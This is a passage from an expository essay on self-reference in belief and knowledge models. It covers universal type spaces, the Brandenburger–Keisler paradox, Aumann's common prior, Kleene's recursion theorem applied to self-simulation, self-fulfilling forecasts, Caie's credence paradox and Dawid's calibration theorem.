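Ann's third level covers the weather together with Bob's first two levels. If Bob heard a forecast of rain, he thinks her number is equally likely to be 0.77 (if she heard it too) or 0.3 (if she didn't). If he heard a forecast of dry weather, he thinks it is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.3. Ann gives the first case a probability of 0.31 and the second 0.69, as the columns of the table show. She knows that her own number is 0.3, but it is still part of her model because Bob is unsure about it.

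Five types are enough to describe the whole situation. Ann may have heard a forecast of rain, a forecast of dry weather, or nothing, and Bob may have heard either forecast. Each type is a probability distribution over the weather and the other person's types. The Ann who heard nothing gives a probability of 0.24 to both rain and the Bob who heard a forecast of rain. That Bob gives a probability of about 0.39 to both rain and the Ann who heard nothing. Each description refers to the other, as Aumann's complete states did, but here we can work them out. We start with each type's probability of rain, use those probabilities to calculate every type's second level, use the second levels to calculate the third, and so on.

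These five types leave out many beliefs that Ann might have had. She might have thought, for example, that Bob sometimes misses the forecast. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that a single model can include every such possibility, and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler construction in 1993. Let S be the set of basic facts, such as rain and dry, and let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over X. Then

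T_Ann ≅ Δ(S × T_Bob) and T_Bob ≅ Δ(S × T_Ann),

where T_Ann and T_Bob are the sets of all their types and ≅ stands for an exact one-to-one correspondence. Each of Ann's types has one opinion about the basic facts and Bob's type, and for every possible opinion of this kind there is exactly one type of Ann that has it. Cantor's diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because there are far fewer probability distributions of the kind the theorem uses than there are arbitrary functions.

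Ann's probabilities for each finite level of Bob's beliefs also fix her probabilities for his whole infinite hierarchy, so the construction does not need another level. This follows from a theorem of Andrei Kolmogorov's. If we choose consistent probabilities for every finite sequence of coin tosses, for example, we also fix the probability of events that depend on infinitely many tosses, such as heads never appearing again after some point. This works if probability is *countably additive*, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

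This is also why probabilities work where Heifetz's sentences failed. He explains that the finite levels determine the probability of the event that Bob's digits eventually settle, whereas what Ann knows about that event was still open after every finite sentence. The proof does require Ann to be certain that Bob's levels agree with one another, that he is certain hers do, and so on. Otherwise some of Bob's hierarchies wouldn't amount to an opinion about her type.

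Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, call the large model *universal*, meaning that any other model of probabilistic beliefs fits into it in exactly one way that preserves everyone's beliefs. The five types above are therefore a small part of it. In the universal model, the way Bob's type determines his beliefs is part of the definition of that type. This gives the answer Aumann wanted for partitions, but for probabilities.

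### Knowledge has no last level

No universal model exists for knowledge. Heifetz and Samet prove this by giving each model a *rank*, which measures how complicated its descriptions of knowledge can get. To find the rank, we start with basic events such as rain, repeatedly apply "Ann knows" and "Bob knows" to get new events, and count the steps until nothing new appears. The umbrella model with four states stops producing new events after a few steps, but other models still produce them after infinitely many.

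To count those steps, mathematicians use *ordinals*, which continue past the whole numbers to a first infinite ordinal, then the next, and so on. We need all the finite steps before we can form the event that Bob's unknown digits eventually settle. The event that Ann knows this comes one step later, and the event that Bob knows that she knows it comes one step after that.

Heifetz and Samet show that one model can fit into another while preserving what everyone knows only if the second model has the same or higher rank. They then construct models of arbitrarily high rank. A universal model would have a rank, so a model of higher rank couldn't fit into it.

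Heifetz and Samet's *Hierarchies of knowledge: an unbounded stairway* (1999) constructs a standard model for each ordinal, similar to Mertens and Zamir's. Heifetz adds that any model without duplicate states fits into some standard model in which the descriptions of the states determine the partitions. So we can make any such model of Ann's and Bob's knowledge fully explicit by choosing a large enough ordinal, but no single ordinal is enough for all of them.

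### A belief that doesn't fit

Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found another kind of obstacle. They ask whether Ann can believe that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. To *assume* something here is to believe it and nothing stronger, so Bob's assumption contains everything he believes about Ann.

Suppose each type of Ann has a nonempty list of the types of Bob she considers possible, and each type of Bob has a nonempty list of the types of Ann he considers possible. Bob assumes a set of Ann's types if his list contains exactly those types, and his assumption is wrong if Ann's actual type isn't on his list.

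1. Let D be the set of Ann's types that believe Bob's assumption is wrong. A type belongs to D if none of the Bobs on her list has her on his.
2. Suppose some type of Ann, a, believes that Bob assumes D. Then the list of every Bob she considers possible is exactly D.
3. If a belongs to D, then all of those Bobs have her on their lists, since their lists are D. But by the definition of D, none of them does.
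4. If a doesn't belong to D, then none of those Bobs has her on his list. By the definition, that puts her in D.

So a can be neither in D nor outside it, and no such type can exist. Either no type of Bob assumes D, or some type does but no type of Ann believes that he does. Brandenburger and Keisler call such a gap a "hole". They take this to mean that if the players can use the analyst's tools, there are statements they can think about but can't assume.

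There are several ways to avoid the paradox, and all of them limit what the players can assume. One is to let them assume only statements without negation. The definition of D uses "none", so they couldn't assume D by that definition. Another is to let them assume only *closed* sets, which contain all their own limit points. We can then build a model in which each non-empty closed set of Bob's types is assumed by some type of Ann, and vice versa. The argument above shows only that D isn't one of those sets. The universal type space avoids the problem in much the same way. It has a type for every probability distribution, but this doesn't require a type whose list is D.

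The problem can arise without a statement that refers to itself. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described an infinite queue of people, each of whom says that everyone behind them is speaking falsely. No statement is about itself, but there is no consistent way to decide who is right. Başkent (2018), in *A Yabloesque paradox in epistemic game theory*, constructs a version of Brandenburger and Keisler's paradox this way, and Karimi gives another that uses a logic of time. Başkent also builds a model in which the paradoxical statement is true, using a *paraconsistent* logic, which tolerates some contradictions without allowing everything to follow from them. For most purposes, accepting those contradictions is a greater sacrifice than giving up D. The hole matters mainly to game theorists whose arguments require that players can hold every belief they can describe.

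### Her own type, the common prior and the basic facts

In the correspondence T_Ann ≅ Δ(S × T_Bob), Ann's own type doesn't appear on the right-hand side. She has probabilities for the weather and for Bob's type, and the usual convention is that she is certain of her own. Partitions involve a similar assumption. When Ann misses the forecast, in the model she doesn't know whether it is raining, and she knows that she doesn't know. Samet shows that if people can be ignorant of their own ignorance, their information no longer forms a partition. The convention fits Savage's view that a person can't be uncertain of her own probabilities, but it doesn't fit a woman who discovers from her behavior that she expected less rain than she thought.

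A *common prior* is the further assumption that everyone's beliefs come from one distribution, which each person has conditioned on different information. The universal type space doesn't need this assumption, because a type already specifies what a person believes given what she has learned. The five types satisfy it, since all their probabilities follow from the forecaster's record and an even chance that Ann was listening.

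Aumann proved in 1976 that if Ann and Bob have a common prior, they can't have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event. The proof uses the set of all states that can be reached from the true one through Ann's and Bob's cells. If Ann's probability for the event is common knowledge, it has the same value q in each of her cells in this set, so the event's probability given the whole set is also q. By the same reasoning, that probability equals Bob's value, r. The set and the prior are the same for both of them, so q = r.

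Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states. Ann can tell only whether the true state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob can tell only whether it is state 4. They are each assessing the probability of the event {1, 4}, and the true state is 1. Ann's probability is 1/2, Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his probability, because he can't rule out state 3, where she wouldn't know whether it was 1/3 or 1.

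Aumann admits that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, and that his theorem might therefore count against the common prior. He replies that each may suspect the other of a systematic error. In 1987 he calls the common prior the only part of his model that doesn't simply follow from the Bayesian approach, and defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Savage's axioms don't require a common prior, since they yield each person's probabilities separately.

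Aumann also describes a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses, yet each can expect to win 3 if their priors differ. He takes such results to show that without a common prior, the theory becomes too weak to be useful. That is a reason for economists to assume a common prior, but it isn't evidence that real people have one.

The set of basic facts, S, is fixed before any level of belief is built on it. Giacomoni cites Aumann's state space as an example of a fixed universe in which knowledge is treated as if it had always been there, and his objection is stronger here than it was for the crown. If S contains only rain and dry, then no type of Ann or Bob includes a belief about a gale at any level. *Unawareness of Theorems* observes that economists often assume the people in a model see the world as the analyst does, which leaves no room for unawareness. If Ann later thought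 of a gale, she would need a new type, starting with a new first level, because every level of her old type is a distribution over possibilities that didn't include one.

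## Can a model contain a complete copy of itself?

Ann's type describes her beliefs about the weather and about Bob, but not the whole model she uses. If we tried to add the model by putting a complete copy of it into its own states, that copy would need a copy of its own, and so on.

The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this regress in 1899 with mapmakers who level a patch of English ground and draw a perfect map of England on it. Because the map is now part of England, it has to show itself. The smaller map inside it has to be perfect too, so it has to show a still smaller one, and so on without end. If the scale is 1 to 1,000 and England is about 600 km long, the map is 600 m long, the map of the map 60 cm, and the next one 0.6 mm. Two steps later the map is a few atoms across, and the one after that would have to be smaller than an atom. This didn't trouble Royce, who had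 an ideal map in mind and wanted to show that a single simple plan can define an infinite series.

Royce's mapmakers want to store a copy. A model might instead refer to itself, just as "This sentence has five words" refers to itself without containing a second sentence. Or its user might want it to predict what she will do next. People often confuse these aims, but a limit on one need not apply to the others.

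### Storing a copy

Suppose Ann's memory is a row of ten switches, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. She sets aside six of the switches to record the state of all ten. Six switches have only 64 settings, so whatever code she uses, at least one setting must stand for 16 or more states of the memory, and she can't tell from the record which of those states the memory is in. For the same reason, no part of a finite memory can record every state of the whole, so a full record would leave no room for anything else.

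This rules out a code that works for every state, but a code can still work for some. If all ten switches are off, the six are off too, and Ann can let "all six are off" mean "all ten are off".

In *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant apply the point to artificial agents. An agent that is part of its world can't model the world in every detail without modeling itself in every detail, and its model of itself would then be as big as the whole agent. They conclude that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". If "every detail" means a record that separates every possible state of the agent, counting switches proves them right for any finite agent that also has to remember something else. But they allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, and be able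 to work out the consequences only very roughly. As a short description, the laws could fit in its head even though a list of the world's states could not.

A reader of *Embedded Agency*, the series that includes the essay, objected that a part can match the whole in every detail, since many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Another reader replied that a fractal needs infinitely many points, while real computers have finite memory. Part of an infinite set can have as many elements as the whole set. For example, the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, but we can pair every whole number n with the even number 2n and have none left over.

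An endless notebook can contain a complete copy of itself, which shows the limits of the objection. Suppose Ann writes one letter on each page. On the odd pages she keeps a weather diary, with R for rain and D for dry. On every even page she copies the letter from the page with half its number, so the even pages, read in order, repeat the whole notebook.

| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
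| Letter | R | R | D | R | D | D | R | R |

The even pages, read in order, begin R, R, D, R, just as the notebook does. They are a complete copy of the notebook, and every fourth page is part of a copy of that copy. The odd pages are still free for the diary. So the fractal objection is correct about infinite memories. But if Ann finds a mistake on page 1, she also has to correct pages 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever. Such a notebook could exist in finished form, but nobody working one page at a time could keep it up to date.

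Giacomoni also argues, in a footnote, that a body of knowledge able to copy itself would show itself to be inconsistent. He cites the catalogue paradox, which he takes from the Swiss philosopher Ferdinand Gonseth. A librarian tries to compile a catalogue of all the catalogues that don't list themselves. If she lists the new catalogue in itself, it no longer belongs there, and if she leaves it out, it does. Nobody can compile this catalogue, because its rule excludes catalogues that list themselves. A catalogue of all the catalogues in the library can list itself in one line. The paradox has the same form as Brandenburger and Keisler's argument about beliefs, and it excludes one rule for choosing entries. It doesn't show that self-copying leads to contradiction, and computer programs copy themselves without one.

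### A program with its own description

Here is an instruction that a person could follow with a pencil:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The same trick works in a programming language such as Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
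print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, and the second prints the template with a quoted copy of itself in place of %r. (The \n starts a new line, and %% prints as %.) The output is the same two lines. In both examples, the quoted text describes only what lies outside the quotation marks. The program produces the rest of the description by quoting that text, so the text doesn't need to describe itself and there is no regress.

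The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do anything with its own description that it could do with any other text. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, includes a short proof. Give every program a number, and let run(e, x) be the result of running program e on input x. Kleene's *recursion theorem* is that for any computable function Q there is a program e such that, for every x,

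run(e, x) = Q(x, e).

Q is the task we want a program to do, and Q's second input is that program's number. The proof has three steps.

1. Take any program t that accepts two inputs. Write a new program, numbered S(t), that accepts x and runs t on the pair (t, x), so that t receives its own number. Then run(S(t), x) = run(t, t, x). Finding S(t) only means copying the number t into a fixed piece of text, so a computer can do it for every t.
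2. "Work out S(t), then calculate Q(x, S(t))" is a recipe with two inputs, t and x. Some program follows it. Call that program k, so run(k, t, x) = Q(x, S(t)).
3. Now apply S to k itself, and let e = S(k). By step 1, run(e, x) = run(k, k, x). By step 2, this equals Q(x, S(k)), which is Q(x, e).

In the pencil example, k is the instruction to write something twice, and S attaches an instruction to its own quotation. If Q returns its second input, e prints itself, and if Q counts characters, e outputs its own length.

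The theorem is compatible with the count of Ann's switches. The program rebuilds its description when needed, in memory outside its own text, so the machine must have spare room. The description also covers only the program, not whatever the rest of the memory holds at that moment.

A computer can't simulate its own computation just by taking its own description as input, which is an obvious alternative to Kleene's method. Suppose we give a universal computer, one that can run any program, a description of itself together with some data, and it computes what it would do with the data alone. As Wolpert points out, its actual input was the description and the data, so it has simulated a different computation from the one it is running. To make the simulated input match the real one, we would have to put another description inside it, then another, and the input would be infinitely long. Kleene's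 program needs no such input because it constructs its own description. John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself rests on essentially the same proof. The design countered the argument that no physical system could copy itself without being destroyed.

A program that has its own description still may not be able to answer every question about itself. Let Q be the task "run program e on x and add one to the result". The theorem supplies a program whose output would have to be one more than its own output. There is no contradiction, because the program calls itself forever and never produces output.

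### A universe that simulates itself

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert uses the theorem to ask whether people could be part of a simulation that they themselves are running. He divides a universe, or an isolated region of one, into a computer and its surroundings, and assumes the following.

- The universe changes in discrete steps by a deterministic rule, and a computer could calculate its state at any later step. He calls this the physical Church–Turing thesis.
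- The computer inside it can run any program. It starts with the program already loaded and then reads in the state of its surroundings.
- The surroundings have a finite number of possible states, but the computer can add memory whenever it needs more, without limit.

Let g(Δt, w, n) be the state of the whole universe after Δt steps, if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. For a fixed Δt, g is a computable function of w and n, so it can take the place of Q in Kleene's theorem. There is therefore a program n* such that

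run(n*, w) = g(Δt, w, n*).

Whatever state the surroundings start in, a computer that starts with n* will print the state that the whole universe will have after Δt steps, including its own state at that moment. Unlike the program that adds one to its own output, it can't run forever, because g always has a value. Each Δt needs its own program, which can be found mechanically.

Wolpert proves that a computer simulating itself and its surroundings at step Δt must finish after Δt, provided that the surroundings have more than one possible state. If it had finished by Δt, its memory at that step would contain a description of the surroundings and of that same memory, and this description would be longer than the memory that holds it. By the time it finishes, the computer can have more memory than it had at Δt, just as a diary can include a complete copy of an earlier, shorter version of itself.

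Self-simulation can also be less impressive than it sounds. In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer copies down the state of its surroundings, cuts itself off from them, and does nothing but count until step Δt. It then calculates what the surroundings were like at that step. Its output correctly includes its own state, which was easy to work out because it had only been counting. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. In a more elaborate version, the computer's own state changes while it calculates the state of the universe at one moment, so it then calculates the state at a later moment, and so on. It produces a series of complete self-descriptions, each out of date by the time it is finished.

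Earlier papers on whether we live in a simulation usually assumed a computer outside our universe. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) claims that nobody could simulate a universe from within, however powerful computers become, because the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself. Kleene's theorem removes this objection if the computer can finish late and keep adding memory. If its memory is fixed, the objection still has force, because a full written description of the computer and its surroundings would not fit.

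Wolpert proves only that self-simulation is logically possible. He doesn't claim that our universe meets his assumptions, and he mentions that cosmology might prevent it from containing a universal computer. If our universe did simulate itself, there would be two identical instances of each person, and he considers it meaningless to ask which of them is really us, since no observation could tell them apart. Lewis's example of two gods suggests that the question is meaningful, because each god could know every fact about the world and still wonder which god he was.

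Putting a probability on the answer would be hard in any case. Wolpert's universes form an infinite list, so they can't all be equally likely, although some writers assume that universes are. Equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity, and zeros would add up to zero, but the total must be 1. Wolpert also doubts that a degree of belief means much here unless a decision with losses attached depends on it.

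### What an observer inside the world can distinguish

A computer that reads in the state of its surroundings at the start has all the data it needs, but a real observer who wanted to predict the world, herself included, would first have to find out its present state. Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random.

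An observer's records are part of her own physical state, so anything she finds out must make some difference to that state. If two states of the whole system differ only in something outside her, her records are the same in both, and she can't tell which is the true one. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in the classical case such pairs exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole system. For example, if the world consists of three switches and she consists of two of them, the world has eight states but she has only four.

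In Aumann's terms, her partition puts two states in the same cell whenever she is the same in both, and at least one cell contains more than one state. The endless notebook is an exception because its even pages determine its odd pages, so two notebooks that follow Ann's rule can't have the same even pages and different odd ones. An observer could know her world completely from inside it only if what is inside her determined everything outside her.

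Breuer's theorem still allows the observer to sort the states into coarse groups and learn which group contains the true one, as the walker does with her forecast. Someone outside the system may be able to distinguish the states that she can't. And since the theorem concerns present states, it doesn't stop her from reconstructing an earlier one later. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described a kind of quantum correlation in 1935, and Breuer also concludes that an observer can't measure correlations of this kind between herself and an outside system. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* accepts the classical reasoning but disputes his conclusion about quantum measurement.

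### Forecasts of oneself

In Royce's example, England doesn't change while the mapmakers work. Demski and Garrabrant instead imagine mapping the final route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different one. The mapmakers can't make that map accurate, however much paper they have.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a similar problem would affect a calculating machine even if the world obeyed classical mechanics. To predict its own future, the machine would need complete information about its present state. But taking in that information changes the state, as does taking in a correction, and the calculation takes time. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who needs a year to write up the first day of his life.

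The argument about information is weaker than it looks, because a machine can rebuild a description of its program without being given one. The argument about time is stronger, and Wolpert's proof that self-simulation finishes late makes it precise. Neither argument rules out a machine predicting roughly what it will do, or a faster machine outside it predicting this exactly. Popper's arguments, which he offered against determinism, count against the view that someone inside the world could always calculate the future in advance. The future might still be fixed even if nobody inside the world could calculate it.

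In a 1960 paper, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, considered what happens when a person hears someone else's forecast about her. He assumed that any change in a person's beliefs involves a change in her brain. Suppose a scientist works out a complete description of what Ann's brain will be like at noon, which will be accurate as long as she doesn't hear it. If she hears it and believes it, her brain will differ from the description, so she will be wrong to believe it. The scientist might instead look for a description that will be accurate if she believes it, but that one may be false if she doesn't, and then she makes no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete description of her future brain state that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject, although an onlooker who keeps quiet may be able to predict that state perfectly.

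MacKay's conclusion applies to complete descriptions of the brain, and a choice is a much coarser fact. "Ann will leave the umbrella" can be true whether or not she believes it, if the small change that believing it makes in her brain doesn't affect what she does. So his argument doesn't show that a person can never accept a correct forecast of her own choice. To show that, one would need to show that hearing the forecast changes the choice.

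Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives a more general limit. He notes that observing, predicting and remembering have the same structure. In each case, someone sets up a device that ends up with an answer to a yes-or-no question about the universe. Because the device is part of the universe, its setup and its answer are both facts about the universe's history. Let u be a complete history, and let Y(u) be the device's answer in that history, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a yes-or-no fact if some setup guarantees the right answer about it.

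One question a device might face is whether its own answer is no. To infer this, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no. In symbols, Y(u) would have to equal −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is 1 or −1. Every device therefore has at least one question that it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. The proof assumes nothing about physics except that the device belongs to the universe, so faster computers and better data would not remove this limit.

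The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, or "demon", that knew the present state of the universe and could therefore calculate its whole future. The proof shows that there is a question such a demon can't answer. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert writes that Laplace can't avoid this by building a second demon to answer that question and an overseer to choose between the two, because the proof then applies to Laplace and all his demons taken together as one device.

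Two separate devices can't always infer each other's answers either. Suppose Ann can set her device so that its answer always matches Bob's, and Bob can set his so that its answer is always the opposite of Ann's. If they could use both settings at once, the two answers would have to be the same and different. So at least one device must lack its setting, or one person's choice of setting must restrict the other's.

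Kleene's recursion theorem gives a similar result for computer programs. A forecasting program that always stops and predicts whether any given program will print yes or no must be wrong about some program. The theorem lets a program use its own description, so we can write one that runs the forecaster on that description and prints the opposite of the forecast. Wolpert compares his limits to Alan Turing's *halting theorem*, according to which no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

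Wolpert's results don't prevent a device from correctly forecasting rain, or most of its own behavior, and he says they refute Laplace only in a limited sense. The self-simulating computer doesn't violate these results, because its final output describes an earlier state of its memory, not the output itself.

Choosing an answer at random doesn't help with the question that defeats the device, because whichever answer it chooses will be wrong. But the device could answer a question about probability. If we ask how likely its light is to show "no" in an hour, it can print "one half" and then toss a fair coin to set the light, which makes the printed probability accurate.

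## What happens when events depend on the observer's own forecast?

Wolpert's device prints "one half" and then tosses a coin, and the printout doesn't affect the toss. Other forecasts change the events they describe. A bank may fail because its customers hear that it will, and a road may stay empty because drivers hear that it will be jammed.

### Announcing a forecast

Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of a town's drivers will take the coast road this morning. The drivers dislike crowds, so if the station announces a share x, the share who actually take the road is 0.6 − 0.5x. A forecast of 0.6 results in a share of 0.3, and a forecast of 0.3 results in 0.45. But a forecast of 0.4 is correct, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The value 0.4 is a *fixed point* of the function 0.6 − 0.5x, which means the function maps it to itself.

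The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and a debate followed over whether social scientists could make predictions that were both public and correct. Two 1954 papers argued that they could, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on forecasts of a commodity's price and the other by Herbert Simon on election polls. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both papers rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

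Suppose the forecast is a single share x, and let R(x) be the resulting outcome, where both are between 0 and 1. The difference R(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0, because the outcome can't be lower than 0, and at most zero when x is 1, because the outcome can't be higher than 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's theorem extends this to several quantities at once.

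The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the station must know R, which depends partly on how many people will believe the announcement. Suppose only half the drivers listen, so that the share on the coast road is 0.6 − 0.25x. The correct announcement is now 0.48, but a station that wrongly assumed everyone was listening would announce 0.4 and see a share of 0.5. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never learn the correct prediction even if one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, adds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

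Continuity fails if all the drivers have the same threshold. Suppose they all take the coast road if the forecast is below one half and avoid it otherwise. Any forecast below one half then produces a share of 1, and any other forecast produces a share of 0, so no forecast comes true. The same problem arises in forecasting the probability of a single event that occurs exactly when the forecast is below one half.

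Real drivers have different thresholds. If these are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, a forecast of one half comes true, because half the drivers have a threshold above it. With a finite number of drivers, the share changes in small steps, so the forecast may be off by about one driver, which hardly matters in a large town.

A jump doesn't always rule out a correct forecast. If all of a bank's customers withdraw their money when the bank's forecast of withdrawals is above one half, and none do otherwise, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both correct. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". In his model, if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction may be possible where a correct private one is not, because the announcement determines what people expect and therefore what they do.

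### A belief about one's own belief

When a forecast has only one listener, like the woman in MacKay's example who hears a forecast about her own brain, her threshold isn't averaged with other people's. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that the problem can arise even if no forecast is announced. Let C be a proposition that is true exactly when Ann's credence in C, her probability for it, is below one half. C can be an ordinary claim, such as that a lamp will be on at noon, if a brain scanner is wired to light the lamp at noon exactly when Ann's credence that it will be on is below one half.

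Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, so Ann's credences in C and "not C" should add up to 1. One defence of coherence appeals to accuracy. Each credence is scored by the square of its difference from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. The lower the total score for C and "not C", the more accurate the two credences are together.

| Credence in C | Credence in "not C" | Is C true? | Total squared error |
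|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | no | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

No coherent pair of credences has an error below 0.5. Suppose she is coherent and her credence in C is c. If c is below 0.5, her error is 2(1 − c)², which is always above 0.5. Otherwise it is 2c², which is at least 0.5. But credences of 0.5 in C and 1 in its negation, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1, have an error of only 0.25. Caie concluded that if accuracy is what makes credences rational, it can be rational to be incoherent.

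The usual accuracy argument seems to prove the opposite because it compares credences while holding the facts fixed, whereas Caie compares the errors Ann would make if she adopted them. According to the usual argument, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. For example, replacing Ann's credences of 0.5 and 1 with 0.25 and 0.75 reduces her error from 1.25 to 1.125 if C is true, and from 0.25 to 0.125 if C is false. But if she adopted the new credences, C would become true, and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

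A good objection to Caie's way of scoring is that it can favour beliefs that go against the evidence. Suppose Ann can see that it is raining, and a neighbour offers to make ten of her false beliefs come true if she becomes certain that it is dry. Accepting might make her more accurate overall, but her evidence still says rain, and most philosophers would call the new belief irrational. On this view, a credence should fit the facts as they stand, and Ann shouldn't choose it for its effects. The lamp violates Savage's condition that acts have no influence on the states.

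But holding the facts fixed gives Ann no usable advice. If her credence that the lamp will be on is 0.5 and she knows this, she can work out that it will be off, so she should lower her credence to 0. Then the lamp will be on, so she should raise her credence to 1, and then it will be off again. Caie's credences of 0.5 and 1 aren't stable either, because she would be certain that the lamp will be off and still half-believe that it will be on.

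Betting doesn't favour coherence here either. If Ann has credences of 0.5 and 1, she will pay 1.50 for two bets, exactly one of which pays 1, so she is certain to lose 0.50. But if both credences are 0.5, anyone who knows this also knows that C is false, and can sell her a worthless bet on C for 0.50.

She can keep a coherent credence of 0.5 if she doesn't know what her credence is. If she thinks her credence is as likely to be below one half as not, she should think C is as likely to be true as false. This means giving up Savage's view that a person always knows her own probabilities. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, calls such cases the "Probabilistic Liar" and argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about them. But someone with no credence in C doesn't have one below one half, so C seems to be false, and she may notice this. Some designers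 of artificial agents let the agent randomize near the threshold instead.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than Caie's. It shows that accuracy alone can't justify coherence when beliefs affect the facts. It doesn't give Ann a reason to be incoherent about the weather, since her beliefs about the weather don't affect it.

### Judging one's own record

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when she gives rain a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability she uses. This is a modest standard. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who says 50% every day is calibrated, even though she has missed the pattern.

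In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated. She starts with a prior over all possible weather records, learns each day's weather, and conditions on it before giving the next forecast. We can test her on any infinite series of days, as long as we decide whether to include each day before we know its weather, since otherwise we could pick only the dry days. Under her own prior, the difference between her average forecast for the chosen days and the proportion of them that are rainy converges to zero with probability 1.

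The proof relies on each forecast being a fair bet by her own probabilities. A day's error is 1 minus her forecast if it rains, and minus her forecast if it doesn't. Given what she knows the day before, the expected value of this error is zero. The errors therefore add up like winnings in a fair game, and their average shrinks to zero over a long enough series. This also holds if only some of the days are counted, as long as they are chosen in advance.

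This applies to any aspect of her record. Suppose she names a temperature each day that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and on 80 of the first 100 days the maximum is above it. Under her prior, the probability of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. For the next day she will again name a temperature and give "above" a probability of one half. She can't decide that her forecasts tend to be too low and correct for it, because she already took the whole record into account when she chose the temperature. Correcting it would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same evidence.

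Dawid found it disturbing that, under the theorem, a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible one would bet everything on her own calibration. Dawid also accepted a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that a person should not give zero probability to anything she isn't prepared to ignore. He suggested treating a prior like a computer system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and replace when it fails. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees the replacement will do better.

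In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane thought the theorem reasonable. To write down such a prior, a person would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology and say how she would respond to each. No human could do this, but someone who had done it would have no reason to change her planned responses later. He also noted that no finite record determines what happens in the long run. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further, arguing that long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event.

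Kadane's reply defends an ideal forecaster whose prior contains all her opinions. Dawid's advice suits everyone else, because a person who wrote down a simpler prior may well think of something she left out. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski gives the example of an observer who is sure that a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, when in fact the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds and each tail halves them, so if the odds started even, a lead of ten heads puts them at about 1,000 to 1. A fair coin will keep producing leads this large in both directions, so the observer will switch between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other forever. Her forecasts will usually be close to one-third or two-thirds, although heads will come up half the time. She could fix this by watching her record and moving her forecasts towards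 one half, but updating by Bayes' rule would not lead her to do this.

### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful but not impossible that some prior might be "self-calibrating", so that its forecasts would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that there is no such prior. His counterexample works for any prior by making the chance of rain depend on the prior's forecast. If the forecast is one half or less, the chance of rain is the forecast plus one half, and if the forecast is higher, the chance is 1 minus the forecast. The forecast therefore never equals the chance of rain. For example, it will rain on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%.

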